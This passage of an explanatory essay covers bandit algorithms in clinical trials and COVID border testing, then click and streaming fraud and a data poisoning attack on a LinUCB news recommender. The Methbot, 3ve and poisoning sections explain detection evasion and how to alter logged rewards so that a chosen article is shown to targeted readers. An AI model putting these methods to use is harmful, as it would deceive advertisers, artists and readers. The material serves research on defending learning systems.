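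Larger trials may give clearer answers. The Oralytics team planned to begin a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, in spring 2025. Another trial, ADAPT, will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks, according to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026). A learning algorithm will send activity suggestions to about half of them, after a first week in which a coin toss decides each one. If the other half receive no suggestions, the trial will measure the combined value of prompting and personalisation.

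## Clinical trials, drug doses and border tests

In 1979 two of the field's leading theorists called clinical trials the "chief practical motivation" for bandit algorithms, yet few trials have let such an algorithm choose treatments. Some of the medical results that bandit researchers cite come from simulations, in which no patient's treatment changed. The main cases are:

| Case | What the algorithm chose | Live or simulated | Facts about the individual |
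|---|---|---|---|
| ECMO trial, 1985 | Treatment for newborns | Live | None |
| BATTLE | Lung cancer treatment | Live | Biomarkers |
| I-SPY 2 | Cancer treatment | Live | Biomarkers |
| Opioid addiction study, 2014 | Addiction treatment | Simulated | None |
| Warfarin study, 2015 | First dose of a blood thinner | Simulated | Genes and medical records |
| Eva, 2020 | Which travellers to test | Live | Country, region, age and gender |

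In response-adaptive randomisation, statisticians change the allocation probabilities in a trial as patients' results come in. If the probabilities also depend on facts about each patient, the method is a contextual bandit, although trial statisticians rarely call it that.

### Thompson's rule and the ECMO trial

In 1933, Thompson proposed choosing each new patient's treatment by what is now called Thompson sampling. Suppose treatment A has worked for three of four patients and treatment B for one of four. If all success rates were equally plausible at the start, the probability that A is better is 90%, so the ninth patient gets A with that probability.

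That is a strong response to eight results. Even if both treatments work half the time, a gap of two or more successes will appear in 29% of trials after four patients have received each one. A single wrong record can also change the probability substantially. If A had worked for only two patients and a clinic had recorded one failure as a success, the correct probability would be 74% instead of 90%.

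The trial that made adaptive allocation notorious used a simpler rule. It tested ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, against conventional treatment in newborns with severe breathing failure. Under this rule, called "randomised play-the-winner", researchers draw a ball from an urn to choose each patient's treatment. In the standard version, the urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and researchers add a ball for the treatment the patient received if it succeeds, or for the other treatment if it fails.

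*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020), a review of the method and the arguments about it, reports that 11 of the 12 babies in the trial received ECMO and survived. The other baby received conventional treatment and died.

The lopsided split was a likely result of the rule. If every baby on ECMO survives and every baby on conventional treatment dies, every result adds an ECMO ball. The chance of drawing conventional treatment is then 1/2 for the first baby, 1/3 for the second and 1/13 for the twelfth. With these probabilities, at most one of the 12 babies gets conventional treatment in 32% of trials, compared with 0.3% if a coin toss decided each baby's treatment.

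The 11 survivors are fairly good evidence about ECMO. If its true survival rate were below 76%, the probability of 11 survivals in a row would be less than 5%. But one death is almost no evidence about conventional treatment, so anyone comparing the two had to rely on what they already believed about how such babies fared.

Researchers therefore ran a second ECMO trial with fixed randomisation, so more babies received the treatment that had looked worse in the first trial. The two papers have together been cited more than 1,000 times. Robertson and colleagues say that trials made little use of response-adaptive randomisation for the next 20 years, largely because of this controversy. One exception, a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn rule but began with a period designed to keep the control group from becoming too small.

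### Biomarkers as context: BATTLE and I-SPY 2

The BATTLE trials in lung cancer brought back adaptive allocation and added context, in the form of each patient's biomarkers (measurable features of the patient or the tumour). Robertson and colleagues describe the allocation probabilities as proportional to the efficacy observed in patients with the same biomarker profile.

In a made-up example with three drugs, the rule might work like this:

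| Biomarker group | Success rates so far (drugs A, B, C) | Chance of receiving A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 2 | 10%, 20%, 20% | 20%, 40%, 40% |

The proportional rule is more cautious than Thompson sampling. After hundreds of patients in group 1, Thompson sampling would give almost everyone drug A, whereas the proportional rule would still give 40% of them another drug. Some patients would therefore miss the best treatment, but the trial would keep producing evidence about the alternatives.

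Dividing patients by biomarker leaves few in each group. BATTLE used a hierarchical model, which shares evidence across the groups, much as Roblox's system does for new creatives.

I-SPY 2 also sets its probabilities separately for different biomarker profiles, but it is a platform trial, so treatments can enter and leave while it runs. A drug that does well for patients with a certain profile "graduates", and the trial drops drugs that do badly. REMAP-CAP, a pneumonia platform trial that its researchers later adapted for COVID-19, also used adaptive probabilities.

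These trials showed that hospitals can run adaptive randomisation on real patients. They are weaker evidence that the changing probabilities make a trial succeed. Robertson and colleagues consider the main feature of I-SPY 2 to be its system for adding, graduating and dropping treatments, and a platform trial could do this with fixed probabilities.

### How much patients gain

The ethical case for adapting is that more people in the trial get the better treatment. Robertson and colleagues measured this by simulating 10,000 trials per method. In the simulations, the old treatment worked for 25% of patients and the new one for 35%. The larger trial had 654 patients, enough for an equal split to detect the difference 80% of the time.

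| Method | Successes among 200 patients | Wrong-way imbalance | Successes among 654 patients | Wrong-way imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 60 | 6.9% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 63 | 3.8% | 210 | 1.0% |
| Method that preserves power | 61 | 0.3% | 199 | 0.0% |
| Everyone on the better treatment | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

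In a wrong-way imbalance, the worse treatment gets more patients than the better one, by more than a tenth of the trial's size. Critics of adaptive trials emphasise this risk, which arises when early results favour the worse treatment by chance. In the worst 2.5% of the smaller trials, Thompson sampling gave at least 191 of the 200 patients the worse treatment.

Robertson and colleagues reply that a coin toss also produces some imbalance, and that the risk depends on the method and on how much the treatments differ. In simulated trials of 200 patients where the new treatment works for more than about 40%, a coin toss is more likely than any adaptive method they plotted to put far more patients on the worse treatment. This comparison slightly favours the adaptive methods, because an ordinary trial can randomise patients in blocks that guarantee equal groups, which reduced the imbalance to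 zero in the same simulations.

Damping is a better answer. Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed raising the two probabilities to a power c, which grows from almost 0 to 1/2 during the trial, and rescaling them to add up to 1. In the example with eight results, Thompson sampling's 90% would become 51% for the ninth of 200 patients. If the evidence were equally strong at the end, the last patient would have a 75% chance of getting treatment A. In the table, damping keeps more than half of Thompson sampling's extra successes and cuts the wrong-way imbalances by about three quarters.

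### Statistical power

Power is the probability that a trial detects a real difference, and very unequal groups usually reduce it. In the larger simulated trial, Thompson sampling gave the new treatment to about 557 patients on average and the old one to about 97. The small group makes the estimate for the old treatment imprecise. A trial split this way would need about 85% more patients to measure the difference as precisely as an equally split trial.

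Robertson and colleagues answer that adaptive methods do not have to lose power. One method aims for the split that produces the fewest failures at a given level of power. The share of patients on the new treatment should then be

√p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates of the new and old treatments. The trial estimates them as it goes. With rates of 35% and 25%, the share is 54%.

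This reply is correct, but the method gives up most of the benefit to patients. With 654 patients, a coin toss produces 196 successes, the method produces three more than that, and Thompson sampling produces 24 more. Maximising power alone can even give most patients the worse treatment. If one treatment succeeds 90% of the time and the other 70%, the most powerful split gives the better treatment to only 40% of patients.

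The conflict is less severe in trials with several treatments, because moving patients away from failing treatments can leave more patients for the comparison that matters. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations of three-treatment trials in which adapting the allocation raised power by 2 to 4 percentage points. A method based on Thall and Wathen's also had higher power than some established multi-stage designs when only one treatment worked.

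The value of statistical power depends on how many people will need the treatment after the trial. Suppose they would all stay on the old treatment if the trial failed to detect the difference. With 100,000 later patients, detecting the 10-point difference would produce 10,000 more successes, so losing a quarter of a percentage point of power would cancel out the 24 successes gained during the trial. With 500 later patients, power would have to fall by 48 points to do the same. Adaptive allocation therefore makes more sense for a rare childhood cancer than for heart disease.

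Some ethicists object that once the assignment probabilities reach, say, 80 to 20, the trial favours one treatment and should not give anyone the other. Robertson and colleagues reply that randomisation is justified as long as experts honestly disagree, even if they are not evenly split. That seems right for modest differences, but it is harder to defend giving patients even a small chance of the worse treatment late in a trial for a fatal disease.

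### Drift during a trial

Adaptive allocation can also confuse a change in the patients with an effect of the treatment. Suppose neither of two treatments has any advantage, but patients who join later are healthier:

| Part of the trial | Patients on new treatment | Patients on old treatment | Recovery rate on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 50 | 50 | 30% |
| Second half | 80 | 20 | 50% |

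Across the whole trial, 42% of patients on the new treatment recover, compared with 36% on the old one. This is because most of the new treatment's patients joined in the healthier half, just as most prompts in the HeartSteps example came during the holiday.

In a simulation that Robertson and colleagues describe, 100 patients joined in groups of ten while the success rate drifted upwards. Such a trial should wrongly declare a benefit about 5% of the time, and the method that preserves power stayed close to that rate. Thall and Wathen's method wrongly declared a benefit about 9% of the time with no drift and almost 15% of the time when the success rate increased by 24 percentage points. For a method designed to give patients the greatest benefit, the error rate rose from 5% to almost 25%.

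According to the review, only a large drift causes serious errors, and researchers can correct for it. One way is to compare patients only with others who joined at about the same time, which gives the correct answer of zero in the example above. Another is a re-randomisation test. The analyst keeps the patients' outcomes fixed, reruns the allocation thousands of times as though the treatments were identical, and checks how often a difference as large as the one observed appears. Both methods can reduce statistical power. Drift is most likely in long platform trials and in epidemics, two of the settings where adaptive designs have attracted the most interest.

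### Running an adaptive trial

An adaptive trial needs outcomes that arrive while it is still recruiting. If recruitment takes six months and the outcome is survival after five years, the trial has no results to adapt to. Researchers can use an earlier signal instead, as the fluoxetine trial did, but this carries the same risk as Thumbtack's substitute reward.

Clinicians must also not know the current allocation probabilities. A doctor who knows that the next patient will probably get the new drug might hold back a frail patient, which would make the drug's results look better than they should. The problem is especially serious with Thompson sampling, because the allocation probability summarizes the results so far.

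Little research covers what happens when recorded outcomes are wrong. Robertson and colleagues knew of only two papers on misclassified outcomes in adaptive trials, both by the same two researchers. Those papers assume that mistakes occur at a constant rate, which would be a poor description of someone falsifying results.

### The regulators' position

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permits response-adaptive randomisation but expects companies to justify using it. The latest proposed rules are in *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards. The ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation on 25 June 2025, and the FDA issued it. The draft mainly covers confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials that companies use to support an application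 for approval.

Its section on response-adaptive randomisation describes drift as perhaps the most concerning problem. It also warns that shifting patients towards the most effective treatment may leave too little data on a slightly less effective but safer one. A company would have to specify the allocation method in advance, control the false-positive rate, and keep its own staff out of the process that changes the probabilities. One approach the draft accepts is to change the probabilities only once or a few times and combine the results from each stage using weights fixed beforehand.

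The draft discourages rules without randomness, such as always repeating a treatment after a success, because staff could predict the next allocation. LinUCB seems to have the same problem, since it always chooses the action with the highest score.

*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in February 2026 drug companies and European industry groups objected to the demand for justification, arguing that an adaptive design would take more effort to justify than a conventional one. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* lists only one final guideline from the ICH assembly of June 2026, an annex on good clinical practice. The next assembly is due on 17 and 18 November. Existing regional guidance remains in force until E20 is final.

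### Simulated treatment for opioid addiction

*Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) simulated an adaptive trial using data from a 2001–2002 trial of opioid addiction treatments, which had used ordinary randomisation. It reported that an adaptive trial would have successfully treated at least 50% more patients. Researchers often cite this simulated result as evidence for bandits in medicine.

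Kuleshov and Precup describe six algorithms, including epsilon-greedy and two versions of the upper confidence bound method. None uses facts about the patient, so the study does not test contextual bandits.

The size of the gain also depends more on the treatments than on the algorithms. An adaptive method can produce 50% more successes than a trial with two equal groups only if the better treatment works at least three times as often as the other. In Robertson and colleagues' example, with success rates of 25% and 35%, even giving everyone the better treatment would produce only 17% more successes. Kuleshov and Precup found that the simulated trials could still identify the best treatment with high confidence, but this is much easier when the difference between treatments is so large.

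### Simulated warfarin doses

Choosing a dose of warfarin is a more natural problem for a contextual bandit. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose depends on a patient's genes and medical history. A wrong first dose can lead to a stroke or bleeding.

Bastani and Bayati (2015), in *Online Decision-Making with High-Dimensional Covariates*, developed an algorithm for situations like this, where the system has many facts about each person but only a few matter. They estimated the weights with the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero. By Slivkins's rule of thumb, choosing among three doses with 100 facts about each patient requires far more than 300 outcomes. If only five facts matter and the algorithm can identify them, the figure falls from 300 to 15, although finding the right five also takes data.

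The researchers tested the algorithm on the records of past patients, in what they call a simplified version of the dosing problem. To mark each choice as correct or incorrect, such a test must already contain the right dose for every patient. It works roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm receives one patient's facts and picks a dose.
2. The researchers compare its pick with the patient's correct dose.
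3. The algorithm learns only whether its pick was right, and moves on to the next patient.

The researchers know the result of every possible choice, so this method, unlike Yahoo's replay, does not have to discard any records. They hide most of those results to imitate a live system.

Bastani and Bayati report that their algorithm gave a majority of patients the correct dose and did better than both physicians and earlier bandit algorithms. But "a majority" can be a low standard. If 55% of patients needed a medium dose, a doctor who gave everyone that dose would also be right most of the time. The comparison with physicians covers only the first dose, whereas in practice doctors test a patient's blood and adjust the dose afterwards.

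The test also leaves out the harm that learning can do to real patients. An algorithm with no prior knowledge has to give some early patients the wrong dose, which only lowers a score in the simulation but could cause a stroke in a hospital. A hospital with thousands of records of correct doses would do better to train a model on them first than to start a bandit from scratch.

### Eva at the Greek border

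In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only a fraction of them for COVID-19. In *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta describe how they and their colleagues worked with the Greek government to build Eva, a system for deciding whom to test. Eva ran from 6 August to 30 October 2020, according to INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High stakes Decisions*.

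Eva was a live contextual bandit, but it allocated tests rather than treatments. Each day went through the same loop:

1. Travellers supplied their country, region, age and gender on a form.
2. Eva divided the day's tests among them. Most went to the kinds of traveller with the highest estimated infection rates, and some went to kinds about which it had little data.
3. Border staff took the samples, and laboratories returned the results.
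4. Eva updated its estimates for the following days.

The reward was a detected infection, and Eva received no feedback on travellers it did not test. Bastani's *Targeted COVID-19 Testing at the Greek Border* calls the method a nonstationary batched contextual bandit, meaning that infection rates change over time and results arrive in groups.

Exploration mattered because an outbreak could begin anywhere. Suppose the infection rate among travellers from one country rises to 2%. Testing 20 of them a day would give a 33% chance of finding at least one case on the first day and an 87% chance within five days. With no tests, the system would continue to treat the country as safe.

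Greece tested about 17% of an estimated 41,830 arriving households a day, according to Medical Xpress (2021). That is roughly 7,100 households, so Eva could learn from far more results in one day than most clinical trials collect in years.

*Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, reported the main results in *Nature* in 2021. According to Scimex's summary, *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021), Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on standard epidemic statistics would have. The second comparison is more informative, because a government with those statistics would have had little reason to test at random.

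Both comparisons are estimates, since Eva made the real decisions and the researchers calculated what the alternatives would have found. They are still stronger evidence than the warfarin result, because Eva had to cope with real laboratories, changing infection rates and travellers who never arrived. Knowledge at Wharton reports that about 18% of the people who submitted forms did not show up.

The number of infections Eva prevented inside Greece is much harder to estimate. Bastani said the country's case count stayed very low for almost all of the summer, but many other things affected it. Greece went into a second lockdown in November after cases rose sharply.

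The Greek government also used Eva's estimates of infection rates to set travel rules for whole countries, so one traveller's result could affect many others. Travellers could not easily fake a laboratory result, but they filled in the forms, so someone who wanted to avoid a test could more easily have given a false region.

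## False clicks, streams and participants: manipulation on record

A traveller who gave a false region to avoid one of Eva's tests would have acted alone and earned nothing. Larger schemes usually involve money. Software can imitate viewers and listeners, and people can click, stream or join a study for money. A publisher can also draw clicks from real readers with a headline that promises more than the article delivers.

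The clearest evidence of manipulation involves software. The table covers three American criminal cases, two in advertising and one in music. The advertising figures come from two press releases by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* and *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*. Most of the music figures come from WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026).

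| | Methbot | 3ve | Michael Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2014–2016 | 2015–2018 | 2017–2024 |
| False audience | Over 2,000 rented servers | Over 1.7 million infected computers | Thousands of fake accounts |
| What it viewed or played | Real ads on blank pages | Real ads on counterfeit pages | Hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs |
| Money involved | Over $7 million paid for false views | Over $29 million paid for false views | Over $8 million in royalties |
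| Outcome | Ten years in prison for the organiser | Two guilty pleas, $15.1 million recovered | 18 months in prison, about $8.1 million to repay |

### Methbot: false readers on false pages

Aleksandr Zhukov ran Media Methane, a company that claimed to be an advertising network. Other networks paid it to place advertisements, mostly videos, on publishers' websites. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, it produced false views instead:

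1. A rented server in a data centre opened a blank page and labelled it as belonging to a real publisher, such as the *New York Times*.
2. The server loaded a real ad onto the page.
3. Software imitated a visitor. It moved a simulated mouse, scrolled, clicked a random number of times, stopped the video halfway, and appeared to be logged in to Facebook.
4. The networks counted a view and paid Media Methane.

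Thousands of visits from one internet address would have looked suspicious, so Zhukov leased more than 765,000 addresses, about 380 for each server, and registered them under the names of large American internet providers. This made the servers look like home and office computers.

Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds, more than $4.8 million. Advertisers paid for views that never happened, and the publishers whose names he used received none of the money.

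White Ops, a company that sells fraud detection, exposed the scheme in 2016. In *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit describes how the prosecution connected the traffic to Zhukov. A White Ops employee explained how visits by bots (programs that act as users) differed from visits by people, such as in time of day, mouse movements and browser details. An FBI computer scientist found that almost all the internet addresses on Zhukov's drive were also on White Ops's list. Google then calculated what advertisers had paid for traffic from the listed addresses, and the trial judge put the loss at $7.6 million.

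A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021, and the judge sentenced him that November. The appeal court upheld the judgment in April 2023. The loss estimate is more reliable than most estimates of advertising fraud because the defence could contest it. Zhukov argued that other people could have used some of the addresses, but the court considered the estimate reasonable.

### 3ve: false readers in real homes

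White Ops and Google first noticed 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), a set of three related operations, while assessing the effects of Methbot. Prosecutors charged three men over part of one operation, which they called "3ve.2 Template A".

This operation used real home computers, so it did not need to disguise servers as them. Malware on infected machines opened hidden browsers, which loaded counterfeit pages with real ads without the owners noticing. The operators checked whether security companies had flagged a machine as fraudulent. Sergey Ovsyannikov, who led the scheme, had helped Methbot's programmers imitate human behaviour and avoid detection software, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*.

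Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) explains why the investigation was slow. The malware checked for security software first, so nothing happened when researchers ran samples on their own computers. It also committed fraud only in certain places and through certain internet providers. Blocking the known addresses would have interrupted 3ve only briefly, since it could quickly get new ones, so the investigators watched it in secret for months while they gathered partners for a joint takedown.

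The takedown followed Ovsyannikov's arrest in October 2018. Per Bjorke of Google reported in *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the “3ve” ad fraud operation* (2018) that 3ve's traffic fell almost to zero within 18 hours. Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko pleaded guilty in September 2019. By May 2022, when Switzerland handed over the $15.1 million, a court had sentenced both men, but the third man, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large.

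Google and White Ops estimated that 3ve generated 3 billion to 12 billion "bid requests" a day at its peak, but these are offers of advertising space, and most need not lead to a sale. If advertisers had paid even $1 per thousand for 3 billion requests a day, they would have lost $3 million a day and passed the prosecutors' figure of $29 million in ten days. That figure covers nearly three years, although it relates to only one part of 3ve. Bjorke warns that growth in requests did not necessarily mean growth in charges to advertisers.

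The figure of 1.7 million computers may also be too high. *3ve*, a technical alert from the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, gives 1.7 million as the number of internet addresses seen over ten days. A home computer's address can change, so one machine may account for several addresses.

### What an advertising system could learn from false views

Methbot faked the context of its ad views as well as the responses. Its records contained the wrong website, the wrong location and a visitor who did not exist. A contextual bandit would treat all of these as facts known before it chose an ad.

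If bots viewed every ad in proportion to its real showings and never clicked, all the estimated click rates would fall by the same percentage. This would change neither the ranking of the ads nor the second-price charge, which depends on the ratio between two click rates.

False views attached to one site could do more damage. Here is a made-up newspaper site whose genuine readers click on 2% of ads:

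| Records in the log | Showings | Clicks | Estimated click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine readers only | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |
| With 10,000 false views and no false clicks | 20,000 | 200 | 1.0% |
| With 10,000 false views, 5% of them clicked | 20,000 | 700 | 3.5% |

In the second row, the system would estimate a real visit to the newspaper at half its true value, and in the third it would overestimate it. A system that predicts purchases would always underestimate the value, however often the bots clicked, because bots don't buy anything.

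Refunds come too late to stop a bandit from learning from false clicks. Google said in 2018 that it refunded advertisers for invalid traffic detected up to 30 days after monthly billing. MSN's bandit could learn from a click in about 15 minutes, so a system with similar timing could act on a false record for weeks before anyone identified it. Engineers could filter out suspicious visits before training, but 3ve's operators were trying to evade that kind of filter.

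The prosecutions established that companies had paid for false views, but not how much those views changed any system's later choices.

### Michael Smith's streams

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected royalties on songs he owned by using bots to play them. He ran up to 10,000 fake accounts at a time across Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, according to NDTV Profit's *The $8 Million Beat*. He enlisted people in the United States and abroad to register accounts under false names, and paid for the accounts with debit cards he had obtained by deception.

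Each streaming service pays royalties from a shared pool, divided in proportion to streams. Suppose a service has $1 million to share among 100 million genuine streams, so that each earns one cent. If a fraudster adds 5 million false streams, each stream earns about 0.95 cents. The fraudster collects roughly $47,600, and a musician with 10,000 genuine streams receives about $95 instead of $100, a loss few musicians would notice.

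Smith's bots played his songs billions of times. Even if the total was only 2 billion, each stream earned an average of just 0.4 cents, so the scheme needed a huge number of them. Smith also had to keep any one song from standing out. In an October 2018 email, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?*, he wrote, "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams." From about 2018, he worked with the chief executive of an AI music company, who at one point supplied thousands of songs a week.

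In April 2023, Smith's bots produced 80.9 million streams through YouTube Music's family plans. Taylor Swift's whole catalogue had 9.3 million on the same plans. Spread over 200,000 songs, Smith's total would be about 400 streams per song, which would hardly look suspicious. The accounts should have been easier to notice. If 10,000 listeners had shared those streams, each would have played about 270 songs a day, or more than 13 hours of music at three minutes a song.

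Prosecutors charged Smith in 2024. He pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison (Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). Prosecutors asked for at least 46 months, while the defence asked for probation and argued that the harm to each artist was negligible. On 6 October 2026, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, followed by two years of supervised release.

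The effect on recommendations is harder to judge than the effect on royalties. If a bot goes directly to a song, the stream does not result from a recommendation, so a system like Spotify's Home-page bandit would not count it as a reward. The stream could still enter the account's listening history, which Spotify's bandit uses as context. It could also raise the song's popularity count, which other recommendation methods may use.

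Spreading the streams thinly across songs probably limited any such effect. Someone trying to push one song into other people's recommendations would concentrate the streams on it, which Smith avoided because a sudden rise could expose him. But 400 plays may be all the data on a song that nobody else has heard.

### People who respond for money

Smith's helpers registered accounts, but software played the songs. A scheme can also pay people to click or listen. Their mouse movements, devices and waking hours are real, so the signals that exposed Methbot would be much less useful. An investigator would have to look for other patterns, such as many accounts responding to the same obscure item and little else. People also cost more than software, and at 0.4 cents a stream, a person who played 20 three-minute songs an hour would earn the organiser eight cents.

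Health studies often compensate participants for their time. But when a study recruits online, the payment also gives people a reason to enrol under a false identity, enrol several times, or have a bot fill in the forms. These impostors want to stay eligible for payment and usually have no reason to care which prompts the algorithm selects.

The false data can still change what the algorithm does. Suppose a prompt adds 60 steps for genuine participants, and 40 of a study's 100 participants are impostors whose recorded steps have nothing to do with the prompts. An algorithm that pools everyone's data would estimate an average effect of 36 steps. If it sends prompts only when the estimated effect is more than 40 steps, it would stop prompting the genuine participants, even though they gain 60 steps from each prompt.

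Using a separate model for each participant, as in HeartSteps, would keep an impostor from changing anyone else's prompts, but the impostor would still distort the trial's average result. The prompts would be most at risk in a study that pooled participants' data, as Oralytics did, but enrolled people anonymously online instead of in a clinic.

Paying for particular results would create a more direct problem. If a study paid a bonus for each walk after a prompt, participants would have a reason to shake their wristbands right after prompts, when action-centring can't separate false steps from a real effect.

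### Headlines that promise too much

Clicks on a misleading headline are recorded accurately. Real readers saw the headline and clicked, so a fraud filter has nothing to remove, but the clicks no longer measure what the site's operator wants to measure.

Buening and co-authors (2024) model this situation as a "strategic click-bandit", in which publishers choose how far to exaggerate. The publisher therefore partly decides an article's click rate, and can take the system's rule into account, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem the click rate is a fact for the system to discover.

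Suppose two publishers each supply one equally good article to a site with 100,000 visits. A plain headline gets clicks on 4% of visits, and three quarters of those readers are satisfied with the article. An exaggerated headline gets 6%, but only a third are satisfied. The site learns which article has the higher click rate and shows that one, or splits the visits equally if they tie. Ignoring the cost of learning, the publishers' choices lead to these results:

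| Headlines | Clicks for publisher 1 | Clicks for publisher 2 | Satisfied readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 exaggerates, 2 is plain | 6,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Both exaggerate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Each publisher gets more clicks by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so both will exaggerate if all they want is clicks. The site's click rate then rises from 4% to 6%, and its operator may believe that the bandit is working well, even though the number of satisfied readers falls by a third.

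Better exploration would not help, because the system has correctly found the headlines that get the most clicks. If publishers can adjust how much they exaggerate in small steps, each gains by exaggerating slightly more than the other, until neither can get more clicks that way.

Changing the reward would give the publishers a reason to satisfy readers, even if they still wanted only clicks. If the site chose articles by the share of visits that end with a satisfied reader, a plain headline would score 3% and an exaggerated one 2%. A publisher that used a plain headline while its rival exaggerated would receive all the visits and 4,000 clicks. If both used plain headlines, each would get 2,000 clicks, and neither could gain by exaggerating.

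Satisfaction is hard to measure. The site can observe it only after a click, and only about one in 25 showings of a plain headline leads to a click. The site would also need a substitute measure such as reading time, which publishers could inflate by padding their articles. Site-wide checks, such as MSN's on session length, do not identify which publisher is exaggerating.

Exaggeration may also be harder to prosecute than fraud. Zhukov and Smith had to deceive the companies that paid them, so prosecutors could charge them with a crime. A publisher that runs a misleading headline may have broken no law, and the operator encouraged the headline through its choice of reward.

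### Was changing a policy ever the aim?

The Justice Department (2018) said in its indictment over Methbot and 3ve that the false page views were meant to obtain advertising revenue by fraud. Smith wanted royalties. In all three schemes, any change in what an algorithm showed to other people would have been a side effect, and the convictions did not depend on such a change. These cases are strong evidence that people will produce false feedback on a huge scale for money, but they do not establish that anyone has deliberately poisoned a deployed contextual bandit.

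Zhukov argued on appeal that some customers of Verta Media, a company that paid him, wanted bot traffic for their own purposes, such as raising their websites' ratings. That would have been an attempt to influence a ranking, though not necessarily one set by a bandit. The trial judge found "zero or close to zero evidence" for the theory. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted that chats with some of Zhukov's other customers could be read as showing interest in bot traffic, but those chats did not help his case on the Verta Media payments.

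Deliberate poisoning could also be harder to prove than payment fraud. Invoices, contracts and bank transfers connected Zhukov to Methbot. Someone who made a rival's article disappear from a front page would receive no payment from the site, and might need far fewer false clicks than a scheme that earns a fraction of a cent from each. To measure the damage, the operator would have to identify the false records, retrain the system without them, and compare its choices with those of the original. Proving intent would require other evidence, such as the attacker's messages.

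## An experiment: falsifying clicks in Yahoo's log

Researchers can measure how false clicks affect a bandit by falsifying a recorded log themselves, because they then know exactly which clicks are false. Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) did this with the public log from Yahoo's front page in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*. Lihong Li, a co-author of the LinUCB paper, also co-wrote this one.

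Ma and colleagues studied data poisoning, which means altering the data a system learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. In their scenario, a news site collects clicks all day and updates its policy at night. Before the update, an attacker gets into the site's records and changes some of the rewards. The next day, the site shows an article the attacker chose to the type of reader the attacker targeted, such as people with particular political views. They call this an offline attack because it happens between updates rather than while the system is learning.

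### The smallest change that works

The attacker wants to give the target article the highest upper confidence bound (estimated click rate plus bonus) for the target reader while changing the log as little as possible to avoid detection.

Write z for the target reader's list of numbers, k for the target article, rᵢ for the reward in record i, and δᵢ for the attacker's change to that reward. In the notation used earlier for LinUCB, article a's score for the target reader is

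S_a = zᵀA_a⁻¹ Σᵢ (rᵢ + δᵢ)xᵢ + α_a√(zᵀA_a⁻¹z),

where the sum covers the past showings of article a. The attacker's problem is to

minimise Σᵢ δᵢ², subject to S_k ≥ S_a + ε for every other article a.

Here ε is a small winning margin, which Ma and colleagues set to 0.001. The matrix A_a contains no rewards, so false rewards can change the estimate but not the bonus. Each δᵢ changes the estimate in proportion to its size, and standard software can solve this kind of problem quickly.

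The simplest case has a single feature that equals 1 for everyone. Suppose a site has shown two articles 400 times each. Article A has 20 clicks and article B has eight. Their bonuses are equal, so the attacker can put B ahead by changing 13 of its non-clicks to clicks. Removing 13 clicks from A would also work. But if the site had 19 articles like A, the attacker would have to remove 13 clicks from each, 247 in total, while 13 extra clicks for B would still be enough.

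The best attack looks different when rewards can take any value. Ma and colleagues give an example with five actions, in which the target is action 2, the one with the lowest score:

| Action | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 2 (target) | 0.097 | 0.605 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.604 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.604 |

The attack raises the score of action 2 and lowers the scores of actions 3 and 5 until the three are almost equal. It leaves actions 1 and 4 alone because their scores are already low enough. The size of the attack is measured by the sum of squared changes, so spreading the change over three actions keeps it smaller than making one large change. If a given change in score added the same amount to that sum for every action, raising action 2 alone to 0.960 would make the sum about 1.7 times as large.

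To lower action 3's score for the target reader, the attack reduced that action's rewards in the records of similar readers. It also raised the action's rewards in the records of very different readers, which tilted the fitted line to lower the target's score further.

### The test on Yahoo's clicks

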